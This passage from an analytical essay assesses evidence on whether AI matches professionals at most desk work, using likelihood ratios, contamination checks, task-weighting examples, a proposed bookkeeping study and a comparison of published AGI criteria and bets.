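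If Reading 3 were true and AI could complete most whole projects from brief to delivery, demand for large contracts should fall too. So far, demand for larger jobs has held up better, which is evidence against Reading 3. However, the detailed studies of Upwork and the software company end in March and April 2026, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. Most of the market data are too old to show how the newest systems will affect demand for whole projects.

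Firms might keep their staff even if Reading 4 or 5 were true. But if AI could replace the median professional in most desk jobs at no greater total cost, as Reading 5 claims, many firms would have a strong reason to try. Only two of 58 firms already paying for AI had eliminated a job, so Reading 5 is unlikely to be true of the systems they had been using. Reading 4, which concerns entire jobs in only some occupations, could still be true without much effect on figures for the whole economy.

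## How to combine evidence that disagrees

Exam scores, project trials, personal reports and hiring data support different conclusions. Averaging them would not help, because they bear on different readings of the claim. A better method is to take one reading at a time and compare how likely each observation would be if that reading were true with how likely it would be if the reading were false. An observation supports a reading only if it is more likely when the reading is true, and the more the two probabilities differ, the stronger the support.

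Statisticians divide one probability by the other to get the likelihood ratio. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasting with AI agents, derives the rule for using it from Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the probability that the reading is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Researchers have applied the method to things at least as hard to measure, such as consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) gives a ratio of about 4.6 for the evidence on whether chickens are conscious, and 0.43 for the evidence on whether the language models of 2024 are.

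### The same observation and two readings

Suppose a reader thinks Reading 1 (many short, well-specified tasks) is 80% likely and Reading 3 (most whole projects) is 20% likely. The reader then learns that a model got the top score on an exam, that it failed more than half of the projects in a trial, and that an engineer is delighted with it. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Observation | Reading | Chance of it if the reading is true | Chance of it if the reading is false | Likelihood ratio | Effect on the reading's probability |
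|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top exam score | 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 80% to 92% |
| Top exam score | 3 | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 20% to 23% |
| Most projects fail | 1 | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | 80% to 76% |
| Most projects fail | 3 | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 20% to 6% |
| Enthusiastic report | 1 | 85% | 75% | 1.13 | 80% to 82% |
| Enthusiastic report | 3 | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 20% to 23% |

The exam score hardly affects Reading 3 because people who doubt that AI can handle whole projects still expect it to do well on exams. The failed projects matter much more, but they don't refute Reading 3, since a bad scaffold or very strict judges could make a capable system fail. The enthusiastic report has little effect on either reading because some of the millions of users will be delighted whatever the truth is.

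If the three observations are independent, the reader can multiply the ratios:

- Reading 1: 4 × 3.0 × 0.81 × 1.13 ≈ 11, or 92%
- Reading 3: 0.25 × 1.2 × 0.25 × 1.19 ≈ 0.09, or 8%

So the same evidence makes the reader more confident of Reading 1 and less confident of Reading 3.

The result is only as reliable as the guesses, but writing them down shows where two people disagree. An enthusiast might think that evaluators usually set AI systems up badly, so that there would be a 60% chance of most projects failing even if Reading 3 were true. The ratio for the failed projects is then 0.75 instead of 0.25, and the probability of Reading 3 ends at 21%, about where it started. The two people now disagree about how well the evaluators set up the system, which they can investigate by trying other prompts and tools.

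### Failures, successes and shared flaws

A failure is stronger evidence when several teams have tried different scaffolds and got the same result. It is weaker evidence when a small change might fix the failure. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol finished a game in ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

Evidence of AI failures also goes out of date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were the main group that had overestimated it, and only slightly. By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions* found that most forecasts about 2025 had expected too much, but it used a convenience sample, and people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be optimists.

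One forecast in that sample was wrong, but only about a year early. It predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro's 37.2% was considered high. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. A failure in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the systems of late 2026 would also fail, though it is not evidence that they would succeed.

A success may instead reflect contamination. Margondai and colleagues cite a check on SWE-bench in which models were given only the description of a bug. The models named the faulty file far more often in the benchmark's own projects than in other projects, which suggests that they remembered the code. Margondai and colleagues therefore trust a result most if outsiders graded or audited it, or if the problems were new, and they discount results that developers report about their own products. By this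 standard, the officially certified gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad counts for more than Microsoft's own figures on diagnosis.

A success can also be real but narrow. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. It forecasts a 90% success rate only for such tasks that would take a person hours or days. The port of Bun was one of these easily checked tasks.

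Even on the same set of tasks, the verdict can depend on how reliable the AI has to be. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time, but only four (21%) reliably. The higher figure is the relevant one for judging what is possible, but an employer who needs dependable work can count only on the lower one.

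We can multiply likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent once we know whether the reading is true. Suppose a model gets the top score on ten exams, each with a ratio of 1.2 for Reading 3. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2, which would raise the probability of Reading 3 from 20% to 61%, even though nobody had tested the model on a project. But if the exams all consist of fully stated questions that a program can mark, a model that does well on one will probably do well on the others, whether or not it can handle projects, so the other nine scores add very little evidence.

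*When AI Designs AI* (2026) tested AI agents in 12 configurations on each of six machine-learning tasks and compared their methods with the best human ones. Ten of the 72 results equalled or beat the human method, but eight of those were on the same task, which uses the GoEmotions dataset. Because the ten successes came from only three tasks, they are closer to three pieces of evidence than to ten. No configuration matched the best human method on more than two tasks.

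Personal success stories have a similar flaw, because people seldom publish their failures. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about false positives in AI-assisted science, explains that positive cases stop being evidence for a hypothesis when the same process would have produced them even if the hypothesis were false. In that case, fifty enthusiastic posts may be no stronger evidence than one.

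*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a statistical method for avoiding false confidence. The method estimates several abilities from a system's answers to test items and gives a range of plausible values for each. The range for an ability stays wide if only a few items test it, or if those items always test another ability too. Predictions of workplace task performance based on these estimates then include this uncertainty.

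### What counts as "most" tasks

People who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether AI matches professionals on "most cognitive tasks". Suppose a department does 100 tasks in 100 hours. In the table, tasks of the same kind all take equally long, and "parity" means that the AI's work is as good as the professional's.

| Kind of task | Number | Hours | Pay per hour | Total wages | Share of tasks at parity |
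|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and routine | 70 | 30 | $20 | $600 | 90% |
| Reports and analyses | 20 | 40 | $40 | $1,600 | 40% |
| Projects and negotiations | 10 | 30 | $60 | $1,800 | 10% |

The AI is at parity on:

- 63 + 8 + 1 = 72 of the 100 tasks, or 72%
- 27 + 16 + 3 = 46 of the 100 hours, or 46%
- $540 + $640 + $180 = $1,360 of the $4,000 in wages, or 34%.

So the AI matches professionals on most of the tasks, but those tasks make up less than half of the working time and about a third of the pay. Similarly, on the Remote Labor Index, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value.

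Counting tasks is the least reliable of the three methods because the result depends on how finely someone divides the work. If a manager split each of the ten projects and negotiations into ten steps, and the AI matched professionals on 80 of those 100 steps, it would match them on 151 of 190 tasks overall, or 79%. The AI would be no more capable than before and would still fail nine of the ten projects and negotiations.

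Wages have a different weakness, because they change once firms use AI. If the department stopped paying people for the 63 routine tasks that AI does well, its wage bill would fall to $3,460. The AI would be at parity on $820 of that, so its share would fall from 34% to 24% because it does the routine tasks well. Evaluators can avoid this by using wages from a fixed year before AI was in wide use.

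The right method depends on the question. An employee who wants to know how often AI could help might count tasks, while an economist would probably count wages. OpenAI's charter, for example, sets the goal of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This suggests weighting by value, although the charter doesn't specify how to measure it.

### A study that could settle Reading 3

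None of the studies so far combines real projects, typical professionals and a full count of errors and costs. Suppose that a sceptic and an enthusiast want to test Reading 3 in one occupation, such as bookkeeping. They could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 400 recent projects at random from the records of many firms, including the vague and tedious ones that test designers usually leave out.
2. Hire two bookkeepers for each project. Choose them at random from people who practise the trade, pay them normal rates and let them use their usual software and consult colleagues.
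3. Give the AI system and the bookkeepers the same brief and files. Let each of them ask the client questions and revise the work twice after comments.
4. Remove names, convert all three versions to the same file formats and ask the client which ones they would accept.
5. Ask specialists to search every version for serious errors, without telling them who produced it.
6. Record the full cost, including the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its work.

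The two sides would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious error and what result would settle the question. They might agree, for instance, that Reading 3 holds for bookkeeping if clients accept the AI's work about as often as the bookkeepers', the AI makes serious errors no more often, and its total cost is no higher.

The bookkeepers' results matter as much as the AI's, because clients might reject a third of competent work too.

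Clients may still recognise the AI's style. The organisers could ask them at the end to guess which version was the AI's, then compare the verdicts of those who guessed right with the verdicts of those who guessed wrong. If the verdicts are similar, recognising the AI probably made little difference.

The phrase "about as often" needs a number. If clients accept 70% of the work from both sides, and the verdicts are independent, the standard error of the difference between 400 AI versions and 800 human ones is

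√(0.7 × 0.3 / 400 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 800) ≈ 2.8 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval then extends about 5.5 points either way, so the study could not reliably detect a shortfall of two or three points.

Serious errors are rare, so comparing how often they occur takes a larger sample. If bookkeepers make a serious error in 1% of projects and the AI does in 2%, researchers need roughly 2,300 projects from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the study in ten occupations would provide 4,000 AI versions, enough to compare error rates overall but not within each occupation. It would also test Reading 3 more fully, since that reading covers many desk jobs. At the Remote Labor Index's average price of $633 per project, the professionals' work would cost about $500,000 for one occupation and $5 million for ten. Office professionals would probably charge more than the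 freelancers in that index.

The organisers should collect the human work first and run the AI last, so that the result describes a current system. If they keep the projects private, they can test the next model against the same human work. Anson Ho's very small trial at Epoch AI had some of these features.

### Criteria that people have already committed to

Many predictions about AI are too vague to check. The last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026* is "AGI 2027", with no definition, as Lee (2026) notes in the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The Manifold prediction market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* takes bets on a claim close to Reading 5. One trader asked whether the AI had to succeed at 90% of tasks, at 99%, or at every task anyone on the site could find.

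Three commitments are more precise. The first is a panel's forecast of when AI would meet a written definition of AGI, published in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The second is a Metaculus question about the first "general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces part of it as of February 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies an older version of the rules in full. The third is a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an independent policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

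| | Panel's definition of AGI | Metaculus question | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human standard | 90th percentile of professionals, based on 2025 performance | Tests that at least some people can pass | From ordinary adults to the most proficient people |
| Breadth | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | All four tests, by one unified system | 8 of 10 tasks |
| Physical work | Excluded | Assembling a model car | Excluded |
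| Cost limit | Running costs up to five times those of human labour | None | About $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task |
| Who decides | A majority of the panel | A demonstration, the developers' credible statement or a small committee | Judges chosen by both sides |
| Date | 2050 (median expert, if it happens before 2100) | April 2033 (forecast in February 2026) | End of 2027 |

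The panel's definition requires a system to beat the 90th percentile of professionals in every desk occupation, which is stricter than Reading 5. It is more lenient on cost, because Reading 5 allows no extra cost. Someone can therefore accept the forecast of 2050 and still believe that Reading 3 is true today.

The Metaculus question is a poor guide to desk work for a different reason. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, pass a two-hour Turing test, and score at least 90% on both a broad set of knowledge questions and a set of programming problems. It would fail if it could not control a robot, even if it did every desk job perfectly. If it passed all four tests, it might still not be able to handle a client's accounts.

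The rules have also changed. The older version on Manifold requires a 90% average on the knowledge test and at least 75% in every subject. The February 2026 text requires only the average, so forecasts made under the two wordings are not strictly comparable. An older question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. That is a sensible rule against contamination, but developers who train on much of the internet could hardly prove they had followed it.

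The bet's tasks are closer to professional work. They include writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing obituaries of *New York Times* quality, and building bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. But Marcus and Brundage classify four of the ten as at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do, including Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage wins only if a system completes eight tasks, which requires at least two of these four. The median professional would never complete eight, so a system could replace most office workers and Brundage would still lose.

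The bet also allows about $1 million per task, more than a law firm would spend on a routine brief, so it tests what is technically possible rather than what a client would pay for.

Brundage has staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he would need to be about 91% confident of winning to break even (20,000 / 22,000). But each has promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity for each donation. An early forecast on Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not four of the ten tasks.

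In a 2024 bet, Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be "strong evidence" of general intelligence. Less than two years later, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Marcus endorsed a stricter definition from the head of Google DeepMind, under which AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, including those of Einstein and Picasso. He is free to prefer that definition, but it doesn't change the terms of the bet, which still requires only the eight tasks.
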